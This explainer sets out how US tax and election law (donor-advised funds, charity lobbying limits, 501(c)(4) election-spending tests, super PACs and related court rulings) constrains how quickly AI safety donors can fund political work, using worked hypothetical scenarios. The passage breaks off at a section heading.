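# How US law limits the speed and form of political spending by AI safety donors

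## What the question asks and the basic legal distinctions

Two bodies of US law regulate private political spending. Tax law governs charities and other non-profit groups, and determines whether donors may deduct their gifts from taxable income. Election law, chiefly the Federal Election Campaign Act of 1971 and the court rulings on it, governs money for candidates, parties and political committees. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) administers it. Both now matter to safety donors, meaning the people, foundations and companies that give money mainly to reduce severe risks from advanced AI. Much of their money has gone to research, but many now want to fund politics too. Political spending changes outcomes only during certain periods, such as the weeks before a vote or a primary, and the law determines which funds donors can use in time.

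Suppose that Congress will vote in three weeks on a bill that would override state AI laws, and that a donor worth a billion dollars wants to stop it. The case is invented but not far-fetched. Republican lawmakers were circulating language to block enforcement of state AI laws in November 2025, and not for the first time, according to Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. The following June brought a House draft from a Republican and a Democrat that would override state laws for three years, the subject of Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September, Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters report of a Senate draft that would override state laws too, but would also put a duty of care on AI firms and let the federal government block unsafe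 models. (A safety donor might well want half of that bill, which is a difficulty no lawyer can remove.)

Suppose the donor's $1 billion consists of $300 million in a donor-advised fund (DAF), $650 million in shares of a company she helped found, and $50 million in the bank. How much of it can she use?

The $300 million is in a donor-advised fund (DAF), an account at a public charity, so it no longer belongs to her. She gave the money irrevocably, took the tax deduction at once, and can now only recommend grants. Some of it could support lobbying through charities, which may lobby within limits, but none of it may reach a candidate. She still owns her shares, but she will usually have to sell them before she can use their value for political spending. If the company has only just listed on a stock exchange, a lock-up may keep insiders like her from selling freely for months.

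The donor can spend her $50 million in cash immediately. She may give all of it to a group that lobbies against the bill or spend all of it on advertisements. She may give an undecided senator's campaign at most $3,500 for his primary and $3,500 for his general election. Offering even a contribution within those limits in exchange for his vote is a crime. The legal limit on her spending therefore depends on both its purpose and which of her funds it comes from.

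### Four things political money buys

The first is research and education. A policy institute might read every state law that the bill would void, identify which have no federal counterpart, and publish the results. Three weeks is a short time for this work, so in practice a donor in a hurry can only spread existing research.

Lobbying is spending to influence legislation. Here it would mean paying people to meet senators' aides and ask for a no vote or an amendment that removes the override clause.

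Issue advocacy is messaging about a policy. It may name a politician, but it does not call for a vote for or against anyone. An example would be a television ad in the wavering senator's state that argues that states should be free to regulate chatbots used by children and tells viewers where he stands.

Election spending tries to change who holds office. The donor might contribute to a House candidate who promises to defend state AI laws, or pay for mailers urging people to vote for that candidate. The mailers are express advocacy because they call for the election or defeat of an identified candidate. Such spending could do little about this bill except show senators what to expect later, because the vote is three weeks away and the next primary is perhaps a year away. In the last weeks of a primary, the order of usefulness would reverse, and election spending would be the most useful.

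The categories overlap, and an advertisement's closing line can change which one it falls into. If the television spot ends by asking viewers to phone the senator and urge a no vote, it is still issue advocacy under election law, though tax law may count its cost as lobbying. If it ends by asking them to vote him out, it is express advocacy. A broadcast, cable or satellite advertisement that refers to a federal candidate within 30 days of a primary or 60 days of a general election is generally an "electioneering communication", even if it never mentions voting. As the FEC explains, anyone who spends more than $10,000 on such advertisements in a calendar year must file a statement identifying the spender and certain contributors. A donor who wants to stay anonymous therefore has to check the election calendar before paying for an advertisement about a bill.

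### Contributions and independent spending

The gap between $7,000 and $50 million comes from three rulings on what the Constitution allows. Under them, Congress may cap contributions, which give money to a candidate or party, but not independent expenditures, which pay for express advocacy without coordinating with a candidate or party.

In *Buckley v. Valeo*, decided in January 1976, the Supreme Court distinguished contributions to candidates from independent expenditures. Congress had capped both, limiting an individual's contributions to $1,000 per candidate in each election and independent expenditures to $1,000 per candidate a year. The Court accepted that both caps reduce political speech, since reaching a mass audience costs money. It upheld the contribution cap because large gifts to candidates can buy improper influence, or appear to, and because a donor who has given the maximum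 can still speak freely in other ways. It struck down the cap on independent expenditures, reasoning that spending not arranged with the candidate is less likely to be payment for a promise and may even be unwelcome to the candidate. It also upheld the disclosure rules. The FEC's *Buckley v. Valeo* traces express advocacy as a legal category to the same decision, in which the Court avoided vagueness in the independent-spending clause by reading it to cover only messages that expressly urge a candidate's election or defeat.

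*Citizens United v. FEC* (January 2010) extended to corporations the freedom to spend independently. Citizens United, a non-profit corporation, had made a film criticizing Hillary Clinton and wanted to offer it on cable just before the 2008 primaries, when the law barred corporations from paying for such material. The Court overruled an earlier decision that had allowed the ban, and held that independent expenditures do not corrupt or appear to corrupt, whoever makes them. Corporations still may not contribute to federal candidates, and those who pay for advertisements must still follow the disclosure rules.

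Two months later, *SpeechNow.org v. FEC* extended the same reasoning to the contributions that fund independent spending. SpeechNow wanted to pool individuals' money and use it only for independent expenditures, but as a political committee it could take no more than $5,000 a year from each person. The federal appeals court in Washington reasoned that if independent spending cannot corrupt, neither can contributions to a group that only spends independently, and it struck down the cap for such groups. The ruling led to super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give to candidates or coordinate their spending with them. The court also upheld the duty to register and report, so super PACs must disclose their donors, as the Center for Public Integrity's *SpeechNow.org et. al. v. FEC* notes.

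The reasoning is open to doubt, and the trial judge in SpeechNow's case doubted it at an earlier stage. He found that nominally independent groups had spent millions on the 2004 elections while keeping close ties to the parties, and concluded that such groups were well placed to sell access to politicians. That seems fair, because a candidate can know who paid for a ten-million-dollar advertising campaign, and be grateful, without having arranged it. The appeals court answered that *Citizens United* had settled the question. The Supreme Court itself has never reviewed *SpeechNow* (Bangor Daily News, 2025), but a case from Maine could change that. Voters there approved a cap on gifts to super PACs in November 2024. A federal judge blocked it the following July (Palanza, 2025, *Federal Judge Blocks Maine's New Limits on Super PAC Contributions*), and an appeals court in Boston heard the case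 a year later (Miller, 2026, *Federal appeals court hears arguments over Maine limits on super PACs*). If Maine won, two appeals courts would disagree, which would give the Supreme Court a strong reason to step in. Unless that happens, a donor can rely on *SpeechNow* in federal elections.

That case also shows how long it can take to settle a legal question. SpeechNow asked the FEC in November 2007 whether it had to register, but the agency had only two of the four members it needed to issue an opinion. The group sued in February 2008 and obtained a final judgment in May 2010, long after the election it had presumably hoped to influence. A donor with three weeks to act therefore has to rely on settled law. She also can't count on avoiding the registration paperwork. The appeals court thought registration was a light burden for SpeechNow, which already had gifts lined up, and contrasted it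 with "ad hoc groups" that form on the spur of the moment. A committee that a safety donor sets up to meet a short deadline would look more like one of those groups, but the court's remark doesn't exempt them from registering.

The Supreme Court's most recent change to the rules, on June 30, 2026, kept the split between contributions and independent spending. In *NRSC v. FEC* the Court struck down the limits on what a political party may spend in coordination with its own candidates. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) stressed that the caps on contributions from individuals and PACs remain, and that super PACs and other outside groups still may not coordinate with candidates. The Court cited the contribution limits as one of the safeguards that made the party limits unnecessary. Hong, Ricciardelli and colleagues (2026), at the law firm Skadden, expected parties to become more attractive to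 donors without displacing super PACs, which can raise unlimited amounts.

### The main safety donors

Good Ventures has for years been the largest funder of AI safety work. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, launched the foundation in 2011. It gives largely on the advice of Coefficient Giving, a grantmaking organisation that was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 and now advises other donors as well. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, has funded AI safety work for over a decade and was an early investor in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

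Anthropic and its staff are the newest large source of money. All seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, according to *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, published in March 2026 by Transformer, an outlet whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. These pledges are not legally binding, and some of the money may go to other causes, such as malaria nets. By that date, the company had given $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safety regulation, and employees had together given $401,250 to campaigns supporting four such candidates. The company's single gift was about fifty times the employees' total, partly because the law caps contributions to candidates but not to groups like Public First Action.

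Many of these donors think AI may become far more powerful within a few years, and that a handful of votes and elections in that time could settle the rules for the most dangerous systems. They therefore expect short, valuable opportunities to influence policy.

### The vehicles compared

The caps below come from the FEC's *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025). According to Political Law Briefing (2025), the caps on contributions to candidates applied through election day, November 3, 2026, and the rest run through the end of December. The FEC adjusts several of the caps for inflation in odd-numbered years, so those will probably rise slightly early in 2027.

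501(c)(3) charities and 501(c)(4) groups are named after paragraphs of the tax code. A 501(c)(4) group is a "social welfare" organisation and can lobby without limit. A traditional PAC is a political committee that takes capped contributions and may give capped amounts to candidates.

| Vehicle | Who may give | Cap on gifts, 2025–2026 | Tax treatment | What it may buy | Donors public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
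| 501(c)(3) charity | Anyone, including companies | None | Deductible | Research, education, issue advocacy, limited lobbying; no election campaigns | Usually not |
| Donor-advised fund | Anyone, including companies | None | Deductible when the money goes in | Mostly grants to charities; no election campaigns | Usually not |
| 501(c)(4) group | Anyone, but foreign money may not pay for election work | None | Not deductible | Unlimited lobbying and issue advocacy; election spending if that is not its primary activity | Usually not, unless they gave for election advertisements |
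| Candidate's campaign | US citizens and permanent residents; PACs; no companies | $3,500 per election from an individual | Not deductible | The candidate's own campaign | Yes, above small sums |
| National party committee | US citizens and permanent residents; PACs; no companies | $44,300 a year from an individual, plus $132,900 a year to each special account | Not deductible | Party work, including spending coordinated with candidates | Yes, above small sums |
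| Traditional PAC | US citizens and permanent residents; other PACs; no companies | $5,000 a year | Not deductible | Capped gifts to candidates; independent expenditures | Yes, above small sums |
| Super PAC | US individuals, companies and unions, except federal contractors | None | Not deductible | Independent expenditures; no gifts to candidates | Yes, above small sums |
| The donor's own advertisements | US individuals, companies and unions, except federal contractors | None | Not deductible | Independent expenditures | Yes, above small sums |

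No row combines a tax deduction with the right to take part in elections. A donor who moved most of her fortune into a DAF for the deduction has therefore ruled out ever using that money to help a candidate, perhaps years before any opportunity to do so arose.

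## What charities, foundations and donor-advised funds may pay for

The rule that keeps the donor's $300 million DAF out of elections dates from 1954, when Senator Lyndon Johnson added it to a tax bill on the Senate floor. Congress left almost no record of why it agreed, according to *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2025), a legal guide for members of Congress. Johnson compared his amendment to the existing limit on lobbying, which he wrongly described as a complete ban. Under his amendment, a 501(c)(3) charity may not take any part in a campaign for or against a candidate for federal, state or local office, however little it spends. It may lobby in moderation, so a charity that wants to affect AI policy quickly has to lobby or do work that falls just outside the legal definition of lobbying.

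### The ban on campaigning

A charity plainly breaks the ban if it endorses a candidate, gives or lends money to a campaign, or hands out campaign literature. Other cases are harder because tax law, unlike much of election law, can prohibit a message even without express advocacy, which is an explicit call to vote for or against a candidate. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) looks at whether a message names a candidate, approves or disapproves of the candidate's positions, mentions voting, appears close to an election, or addresses an issue that divides the candidates.

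A think tank that graded House candidates on AI safety and published the grades in October would risk its tax exemption, even if its criteria were nonpartisan. It could send all the candidates the same neutral questions and print their answers unedited, but a guide that covered only AI might still look biased, since the IRS prefers guides on a range of issues. The IRS's *Restriction of political campaign intervention by Section 501(c)(3) tax-exempt organizations* also permits public forums and voter registration drives if they favour no candidate or party. Staff may campaign in a private capacity, provided that the charity does not pay for it and nobody suggests that the charity shares their views.

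A charity that breaks the ban can lose its tax exemption and its ability to offer donors a deduction. Whether or not it loses the exemption, it may owe a tax of 10% of what it spent, and another 100% if it fails to correct the breach by recovering what money it can and putting safeguards in place. Managers who knowingly approved the spending owe 2.5% of it themselves, up to $5,000, and those who refuse to correct it owe 50%, up to $10,000, under the Internal Revenue Code's *Taxes on Political Expenditures of Section 501(c)(3) Organizations*.

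The IRS does not often enforce the ban. It investigated 205 charities for alleged campaign activity in fiscal years 2010 to 2017, about 25 a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Litigation Highlights Debate About IRS Enforcement* (2026). But it still revokes exemptions, as it did in *Determination Letter 202535013* (2025) for a charity that had broken the ban more than once. A safety charity with rich opponents probably shouldn't assume that the IRS will overlook a violation.

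### What the church case has changed

A lawsuit by religious groups has led some people to think the ban is disappearing. In August 2024, two churches and two religious non-profits, including the National Religious Broadcasters, sued the IRS, arguing that the ban violates their freedom of speech and religion. The government at first asked the court to dismiss the case. After the change of administration in 2025, it joined the plaintiffs in asking for an order that would stop the IRS from enforcing the ban against the two churches.

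A federal judge in Texas dismissed the Johnson Amendment case on March 31, 2026. He held that federal law does not let courts block the enforcement of tax rules in advance, so he did not rule on the constitutional question. The plaintiffs appealed. *DOJ Asks Fifth Circuit to Revive NRB's Johnson Amendment Case* (da Silva, 2026), written for the broadcasters' association, reports that the Justice Department asked the appeals court in September to revive the case. The appeal concerns only whether the judge should have dismissed it. The Treasury Department's *Treasury and IRS to Provide Guidance to Religious Organizations* (2026) promised new guidance later in the year on how the ban applies to houses of worship.

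The government's new position doesn't help an AI policy institute, because it covers only what a house of worship tells its own congregation, through its usual channels, in connection with religious services. Members of Congress have repeatedly introduced a broader bill, the Free Speech Fairness Act, which would let any charity make campaign statements in the ordinary course of its work if they cost almost nothing. The bill has never passed, and it would not cover an advertising campaign.

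The Supreme Court has never ruled on a free-speech challenge to the campaign ban. It upheld the lobbying limit in *Regan v. Taxation With Representation of Washington* (1983), reasoning that Congress need not subsidise speech that people remain free to pay for themselves. The Court added that the group in that case could lobby through a 501(c)(4) organisation and do its other work through a separate charity. Many advocacy organisations now use this structure.

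### How much a charity may lobby

By default, lobbying may be "no substantial part" of a charity's activities. Nobody has defined "substantial" as a fixed number. The IRS considers both the money and the time, including volunteers' time, that a charity devotes to lobbying. Chung reports that courts have accepted lobbying at between 5% and 20% of a charity's spending, but they also consider how central lobbying is to the charity's purpose, so even a low percentage can exceed the limit. A charity that exceeds the limit in a single year can lose its tax exemption. It then owes a tax of 5% of that year's lobbying spending, and managers who knew the risk may owe another 5%.

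Since 1976 most charities have been able to choose a numerical test instead, by making what lawyers call the 501(h) election. The limit depends on how much the charity spends each year on its charitable purposes, lobbying included. It may spend on lobbying:

- 20% of the first $500,000
- 15% of the next $500,000
- 10% of the next $500,000
- 5% of everything above that, up to a total limit of $1 million

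A charity may spend no more than a quarter of the limit on grassroots lobbying, which means urging the public to press legislators. The rest is for direct lobbying, in which the charity itself approaches legislators or their staff.

A charity that spends $2 million a year may therefore spend up to $250,000 of it on lobbying ($100,000 + $75,000 + $50,000 + $25,000). For one that spends $17 million, the limit is $1 million, made up of $225,000 for the first $1.5 million and $775,000 for the remaining $15.5 million. The same scale would give a charity that spends $50 million a limit of $2.65 million, but the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* confirms that the limit is capped at $1 million.

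| Charity's yearly spending | Lobbying limit | Share of spending | Most it may spend on grassroots lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $250,000 | 12.5% | $62,500 |
| $17 million | $1 million | 5.9% | $250,000 |
| $50 million | $1 million | 2% | $250,000 |

The limit stops growing just where a very rich donor would want to use it. If she gives another $33 million a year to the charity that spends $17 million, she does not add a dollar to what it may spend on lobbying. She would do better with several small charities. Eight that spend $2 million each may lobby with $2 million between them, while a single charity that spends $16 million may use only $950,000. (They must be truly independent, because the tax code combines the limits of affiliated charities.)

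A very large charity might prefer the vague test, because courts have tolerated a 5 per cent share, which is $2.5 million on a budget of $50 million. But the charity could lose its tax exemption if a judge later decided that its work failed the test.

The election looks like the obvious choice for a small charity that expects to lobby, but Chung cites a 2012 estimate that fewer than 2% of eligible charities had made it. The form is one page long, according to Political Law Briefing. Only spending counts toward the limit, so unpaid volunteers' time doesn't use it up. The penalty for exceeding the limit is a mild 25% tax on the excess, and the charity loses its exemption only if its lobbying over four years normally exceeds 150% of its limits.

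In an example from the regulations, which FindLaw reproduces, a charity exceeds its lobbying limit in three years out of four. It would owe tax for those three years but keep its exemption, because the $420,000 it spent over the four years was 118% of its combined limits of $355,000. By the same arithmetic, a $50 million charity that had made the election years earlier and then not lobbied for three years could spend $6 million on lobbying in the fourth and keep its exemption. It would owe $1.25 million in tax, and at most $1.5 million of its spending could go to grassroots work. Few boards would plan to do this, but they could in an emergency.

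### What counts as lobbying

The legal definition of lobbying is narrower than the everyday one. The federal regulation *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications* (eCFR) covers charities that have made the 501(h) election. Their messages to legislators count as direct lobbying only if they refer to specific legislation and take a view on it. A message to another official who helps shape legislation counts only if it meets the same test and its main purpose is to influence a bill.

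To count as grassroots lobbying, a message to the public must also encourage people to act. A newsletter article that only praises a bill and recommends its passage is not lobbying. It becomes grassroots lobbying if it asks readers to contact their senator, prints the senator's telephone number, supplies a petition or even just identifies the senator as undecided on the bill. The earlier television spot about a wavering senator's position could therefore use up a charity's grassroots limit if it mentioned the bill. The rules also presume that some paid mass-media advertisements about highly publicised bills are lobbying, so a charity should have a lawyer check any such advertisement first.

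Nonpartisan analysis does not count as lobbying. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Propaganda influencing legislation* (2012), it may argue for a position if it presents the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to form their own opinion. A charity could therefore conclude in the survey of state AI laws described earlier that a federal override is a mistake, and send the survey to all 100 senators, without the spending counting toward its lobbying limit.

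The cost of the survey can count as lobbying if the charity later uses it to urge people to contact legislators. In one of the regulation's examples, an organisation gives a report that takes a view on a bill to only 50 people. Two months later it mails the report to 10,000 people with a letter urging them to write to their senators. The cost of preparing the report then counts as grassroots lobbying, along with the cost of the mailing. A charity can keep the preparation costs from counting by distributing the research widely without the appeal, either before the mailing or at the same time. Preparation costs paid more than six months before the appeal do not count.

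Technical advice does not count as lobbying when a legislative body or committee asks for it in writing, but testimony that a charity volunteers is direct lobbying. An expert who wants to testify on an AI bill therefore has a good reason to wait for a written request. Comments on proposed regulations are not lobbying either, because an agency writing rules is not a legislature. A charity may spend as much as it likes telling an agency how to implement an AI law that Congress has passed.

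Advocacy on ballot measures counts as lobbying rather than campaigning because it involves no candidate. The regulations treat voters as the legislature, so urging them to vote for or against a measure is direct lobbying, and a charity may spend its whole lobbying limit on it rather than only the quarter allowed for grassroots lobbying. Urging the Senate to confirm or reject a nominee to run an agency also appears to be lobbying, according to Chung.

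### Private foundations

A private foundation is a charity that gets its money from one or a few sources, as Good Ventures does. It can't make the 501(h) election, and it owes a 20% tax on almost anything it spends on lobbying. If it doesn't correct the spending in time, it owes another 100%. A manager who knowingly agreed to the spending owes 5%, up to $10,000. Most foundations therefore don't lobby themselves, but they can support charities that do in two ways.

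The simpler way is a general-support grant, which the charity may spend as it sees fit. The IRS's *General support grants to public charities* explains that the foundation owes no tax even if the charity later spends the money on lobbying, so long as the foundation did not earmark it for that. An oral agreement about how the charity will use the money counts as earmarking.

The other way is a grant for a specific project that includes some lobbying. The foundation may give as much as the charity has budgeted for the project's non-lobbying costs. In an example from the regulations, a project has a budget of $200,000, including $20,000 for lobbying. A foundation can give up to $180,000 without owing tax. If it gives the full $200,000, it has made a taxable expenditure of $20,000. The limit applies separately to each foundation's total grants for the project, so two foundations could give $100,000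 each and together fund the whole project, including the lobbying.

Many foundations restrict lobbying more than they need to. The Alliance for Justice's *Project Grant Rule* (2023) explains that a project grant doesn't have to forbid lobbying, contrary to a common belief. It also notes that a fiscally sponsored group, meaning one that operates as a project inside a larger charity, cannot receive a general-support grant of its own and needs a project grant with a budget. Young policy groups often start this way, so they should have that budget ready.

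A foundation may rely on the charity's budget unless it has reason to doubt it. In another of the regulation's examples, a charity plans to spend half of a $100,000 yearly project budget on lobbying but actually spends $90,000 on it. The foundation owes no tax on the $40,000 it has already paid. But once it learns of the actual spending, it can't rely on the same budget for the next payment.

### Donor-advised funds and grants to 501(c)(4) groups

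Section 4966 of the tax code puts a 20% tax on a DAF's sponsor, the charity that holds the account, if it makes a grant from the account to an individual, or to an organisation for a purpose that isn't charitable. Grants to ordinary public charities are exempt, so a donor may recommend general support for a charity that lobbies within its limit, and the charity may lobby with the money. A grant earmarked for lobbying would count against the sponsor's own lobbying limit, which all its donors share, so the sponsor will probably refuse to make one.

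Foundations and DAFs can also give to 501(c)(4) groups, but only for charitable work such as research or public education that isn't lobbying. A foundation could pay a 501(c)(4) group to study how state AI laws work, for example, but not to employ a lobbyist. The tax code requires the grantmaker to exercise "expenditure responsibility", which means checking the group beforehand, signing an agreement that restricts the money, collecting reports on the spending and reporting the grant to the IRS. The grantmaker can't give general support, because the safe harbour for unrestricted grants protects only gifts to public charities. Many DAF sponsors decline to fund 501(c)(4) groups because of the extra work and risk.

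An ordinary public charity has more freedom. It may pay a 501(c)(4) group to lobby if it counts the grant against its own lobbying limit. It must also prohibit election spending in the written terms of the grant, because the group could spend unrestricted money on elections, which the charity may not fund even indirectly.

### Why charitable money cannot go back

Once money is in a charity, a foundation or a DAF, it cannot be spent on elections, even indirectly. A grantmaker that gives to a 501(c)(4) social welfare group has to keep the money out of campaigns. A loan does not avoid this restriction either, because the IRS has treated a charity's loan to a political organisation as a contribution when the charity did not control how the money was used. Under section 504 of the tax code, as the IRS explains, a charity that loses its exemption for campaigning or excessive lobbying can never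 become a 501(c)(4) group.

Money can move the other way, from personal funds to charity, at any time, so a donor who is unsure can keep her cash and decide later. This difference matters particularly to AI safety donors, because some who have pledged their wealth to charity may come to think that elections matter more than research.

A donor who has already put money in a DAF can free up cash for politics by making all her research grants from the DAF. If she had planned to give research institutes $20 million in cash this year, and the DAF can make those grants instead, she has $20 million for any lawful political use. This works only while she still has planned charitable gifts that the DAF can take over.

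### A bill in ten days

Suppose a Senate committee will vote in ten days on a bill that overrides state AI laws, and other groups ask a safety charity to help stop it. The charity spends $2 million a year, has done no lobbying this year and has never made the 501(h) election. It can make the election that day. The election covers the whole tax year in which the charity files the form, so the charity now has a $250,000 lobbying limit and doesn't have to work out what "substantial" means.

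Most of what the charity would want to do fits easily within its lobbying limit. It can publish a fair but critical analysis of the bill and send it to every member of the committee without using any of that limit. Its staff can then meet senators' aides and ask for a no vote, which is direct lobbying. If ten employees did nothing else for ten days, their time might cost $50,000. The charity may spend only $62,500 asking the public to call their senators, which would buy little television advertising. A 501(c)(4) group would have to pay for a larger campaign.

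If a donor gives the charity another $1 million and the charity spends it all by the end of the year, its lobbying limit rises by only $50,000. A foundation owes the 20% tax if its programme officer telephones on the second day and agrees with the charity that a new grant will go to fighting the bill, because that agreement earmarks the grant. If the foundation had instead made an unrestricted grant in January, the charity could have chosen to spend that money fighting the bill.

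If a senator on the committee faces a primary that month, the charity may still name him in an advertisement about the vote, because the IRS takes into account that the timing follows a scheduled vote. The advertisement should not mention his record, his opponent or the election. The charity should take it down once the committee has voted, because it may start to look like campaigning if it is still running a week later.

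## How much a social welfare group may spend on elections

A 501(c)(4) group can pay for the television campaign that would break a charity's lobbying limit. It can also help a candidate win, which no charity may do, as long as election work isn't its main activity. The exact spending limit is unclear. The literal text of the tax code permits no election spending, but an IRS commissioner once put the limit at just under half of a group's money. Many lawyers advise 40% or less, and a lawsuit in Washington could change the limit.

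### Starting a group

The tax code exempts non-profit organisations "operated exclusively for the promotion of social welfare", which in practice means groups that work for the community at large rather than for a company or a few members. According to Chung, a group that mainly serves one political party might not qualify. A safety group therefore has a legal reason, as well as a political one, to work with both parties.

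Founders can set up a social welfare group quickly. Once the group exists under state law, they have 60 days to notify the IRS, according to its *Form 8976 Notice of Intent to Operate Under Section 501(c)(4)*. They file the form online and pay $50. The IRS normally acknowledges it within another 60 days, but the group can start work in the meantime. According to the National Law Review, the acknowledgement only confirms that the group has given notice, and a group that wants a ruling on its tax status has to apply separately.

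A group that wants to spend quickly probably shouldn't wait for the IRS to rule on whether it qualifies as a social welfare group. Freedom Path, a conservative advocacy group, applied in January 2011 and got its final refusal in February 2020, after the IRS had paused the case for several years because of a lawsuit. Without waiting for a ruling, a new group funded by a safety donor could run its first advertisements within weeks, but it would risk the IRS later deciding that it never qualified.

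A social welfare group can lobby as much as it likes because Congress limited lobbying by charities but not by 501(c)(4) groups. Chung reports that a group may even do nothing but lobby, if the lobbying serves its social purpose. Taxpayers don't subsidise that lobbying, since donors generally can't deduct their gifts. Lobbying also counts as social welfare work, so each dollar a group spends lobbying against a federal override of state AI laws allows it to spend some more on elections.

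### From "exclusively" to "primarily"

The word "exclusively" dates from 1913. A 1959 Treasury regulation softened it by letting a group qualify if it is "primarily engaged" in promoting the common good. Under the same regulation, working for or against a candidate does not count as promoting social welfare. In a 1981 ruling, the IRS concluded from these provisions that a group may campaign as long as it mainly promotes social welfare, a rule known as the primary-activity test.

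The IRS has never put an official number on "primarily". In 2015 its commissioner, John Koskinen, said that a group was safe if it spent less than 49% of its money on politics. The IRS was then working on clearer rules, which it had proposed in 2013. Congress then put a clause in its spending law for 2016 that forbade any new guidance on the question, and it has kept renewing the clause.

Lawyers have had to set their own limits. Tuck, Dickerson and Reid (2025), in *Nonprofits Face Uncertainty Over Political Activity Rules*, read past practice as allowing up to 40% of a year's spending. The law firm Steptoe's *The state of play for 501c4s* mentions 50%, 40% and 30% without recommending one.

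Besides spending, the IRS may look at how staff and volunteers use their time, how the group uses its buildings and equipment, and where its funds come from. A group that puts 45% of its budget but almost none of its employees' time into television advertisements for a candidate might seem less political than its spending alone would suggest, while one that sends hundreds of volunteers to knock on doors before a primary might seem more so.

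### What counts as election work

An advertisement that asks people to vote for someone always counts as election spending. For everything else, the IRS has used a list of eleven factors since 2004. Some resemble those it applies to charities, such as whether the advertisement names a candidate and how close the election is. An advertisement is also more likely to count if it targets voters in a particular race or isn't part of an ongoing series on the same subject.

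An advertisement is less likely to count as election spending if it identifies a particular bill, runs just before a vote or hearing that the group doesn't control, and mentions the politician only as someone who can act on the bill. The IRS has never said how much weight each factor carries.

Whether Freedom Path's spending would pass a 50% test depends on the definition of campaign work. In 2012 the group paid for advertisements and mailers about Senator Orrin Hatch of Utah, who was seeking re-election. The IRS first decided that about 60% of the group's direct spending that year was campaign work. An IRS appeals officer later lowered that to 52%. The figure was only about 30% under election law's definition of express advocacy, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Freedom Path, Inc. v. Internal Revenue Service* (2025). Campaign Legal Center and CREW's *Amici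 Curiae Brief* (2026), by two organisations that want more disclosure of political money, puts the figure at 84%, using the same records.

On September 30, 2025, the court held that the regulation and the list of factors were too vague to apply to Freedom Path. A rule that affects political speech must give people fair warning of what it forbids and must not let officials enforce it as they please. But neither side had offered a better test that fitted the law, so the judge did not grant the exemption and asked for new proposals.

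The answers ranged from no limit to zero. Freedom Path argued that all election advocacy promotes social welfare, so a group could do nothing but election advocacy, and offered 49% as a fallback. The IRS said that campaign work must be "no substantial part" of a group's activities, which it put well below 49%, but it would not name a figure. Donald Tobin, a tax law professor, proposed a small fixed percentage combined with a dollar threshold, according to TaxProf Blog's *Freedom Path v. IRS Amicus Brief*. Campaign Legal Center and CREW argued for zero, since a group that wants to do election work can set up a sister political organisation that discloses its donors.

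On the wording alone, the argument for zero seems the strongest, because it is hard to see how a group can work "exclusively" for one purpose and spend 49% of its money on another. Courts also no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute, following a 2024 Supreme Court decision. That year a federal appeals court in New Orleans set aside the "primarily" test in *Memorial Hermann*, a case about a health-care organisation, and asked whether the group had any substantial purpose other than social welfare. Chung is more cautious about what this changes, because courts have often treated the two tests as the same. A judge may well also hesitate to ban what the IRS has openly allowed for decades.

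At a hearing on May 12, 2026, the government asked the judge not to set a bright-line test, according to Law360's *FREEDOM PATH, INC v. INTERNAL REVENUE SERVICE et al*. The 2025 ruling covers only Freedom Path, so the old factors still apply to other groups. A safety group planning for the 2028 elections would be wise to budget for a limit well under half.

The IRS rarely enforces the limit, but a group that opposes rich and well-connected companies can't count on being left alone. Campaign Legal Center and CREW say that enforcement stopped after a 2013 scandal, when the Treasury's inspector general found that the IRS had selected applications for review based on names such as "Tea Party". More recently, Steptoe cites an October 2025 *Wall Street Journal* report that the Trump administration wanted to make it easier to open criminal tax inquiries into left-leaning groups.

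A group that fails the test loses its exemption but may owe little extra tax. If elections are its main activity, it can become a political organisation under section 527 of the tax code and still pay no tax on the money it raises for campaigns. But it would have to disclose its donors, some of whom may have chosen a 501(c)(4) group to avoid disclosure.

### Forty million dollars for a primary

Suppose a 501(c)(4) group plans to spend $30 million this year on lobbying, polling and issue advocacy. A donor then gives it $40 million to use in a Senate primary two months away. If the group spends the whole gift on the primary, election work will make up $40 million of its $70 million budget, or 57%. That share fails even the most generous version of the test the IRS has accepted.

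With a total budget of $70 million, the group must keep its election spending below $35 million, so more than $5 million of the new gift has to go to ordinary advocacy. To spend the whole $40 million on the primary, it would have to raise its ordinary spending from $30 million to more than $40 million, which would require more than $10 million in additional funding. A lower limit would make this much harder. The last row below uses 10% only as an illustration of an "insubstantial" share, because the IRS hasn't given a number.

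| Limit on election work | Most the group could spend on the primary from $70 million | Ordinary spending needed to support $40 million of election work |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50% | Just under $35 million | Just over $40 million |
| 40% | $28 million | $60 million |
| 30% | $21 million | $93.3 million |
| 10% | $7 million | $360 million |

Lawyers usually apply the percentage to a whole year, which makes the two-month deadline less of a problem. The group can spend heavily on the primary in May and catch up with ordinary advocacy by December. But it may fail to catch up if other donors lose interest after the primary, or it may run out of useful things to do and buy advertisements that improve the percentage but achieve almost nothing else.

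Some of the ordinary spending will go to work that the group wanted to do anyway. In July 2026 Public First Action, which backs AI safety regulation and its supporters in Congress, announced a $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards among Republicans and conservatives (Baeza Garcia 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). If all of that went on persuading people about policy, the group could spend almost $15 million on elections under the 50% reading, but only $10 million under the 40% one.

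A 501(c)(4) group that spends on elections also owes a tax of 21% on its investment income or its election spending, whichever is less. The tax is usually small. If the $40 million sat in the bank for the full two months at 4% a year, it would earn about $267,000, and the group would owe about $56,000. A group with a large endowment could owe more, but it can avoid the tax by running its campaign work through a separate fund that reports its finances publicly.

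The donor could avoid this calculation by giving the $40 million to a super PAC, but her name would become public. A donor who doesn't mind that has little reason to send election money through a 501(c)(4) group.

### "Leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer"

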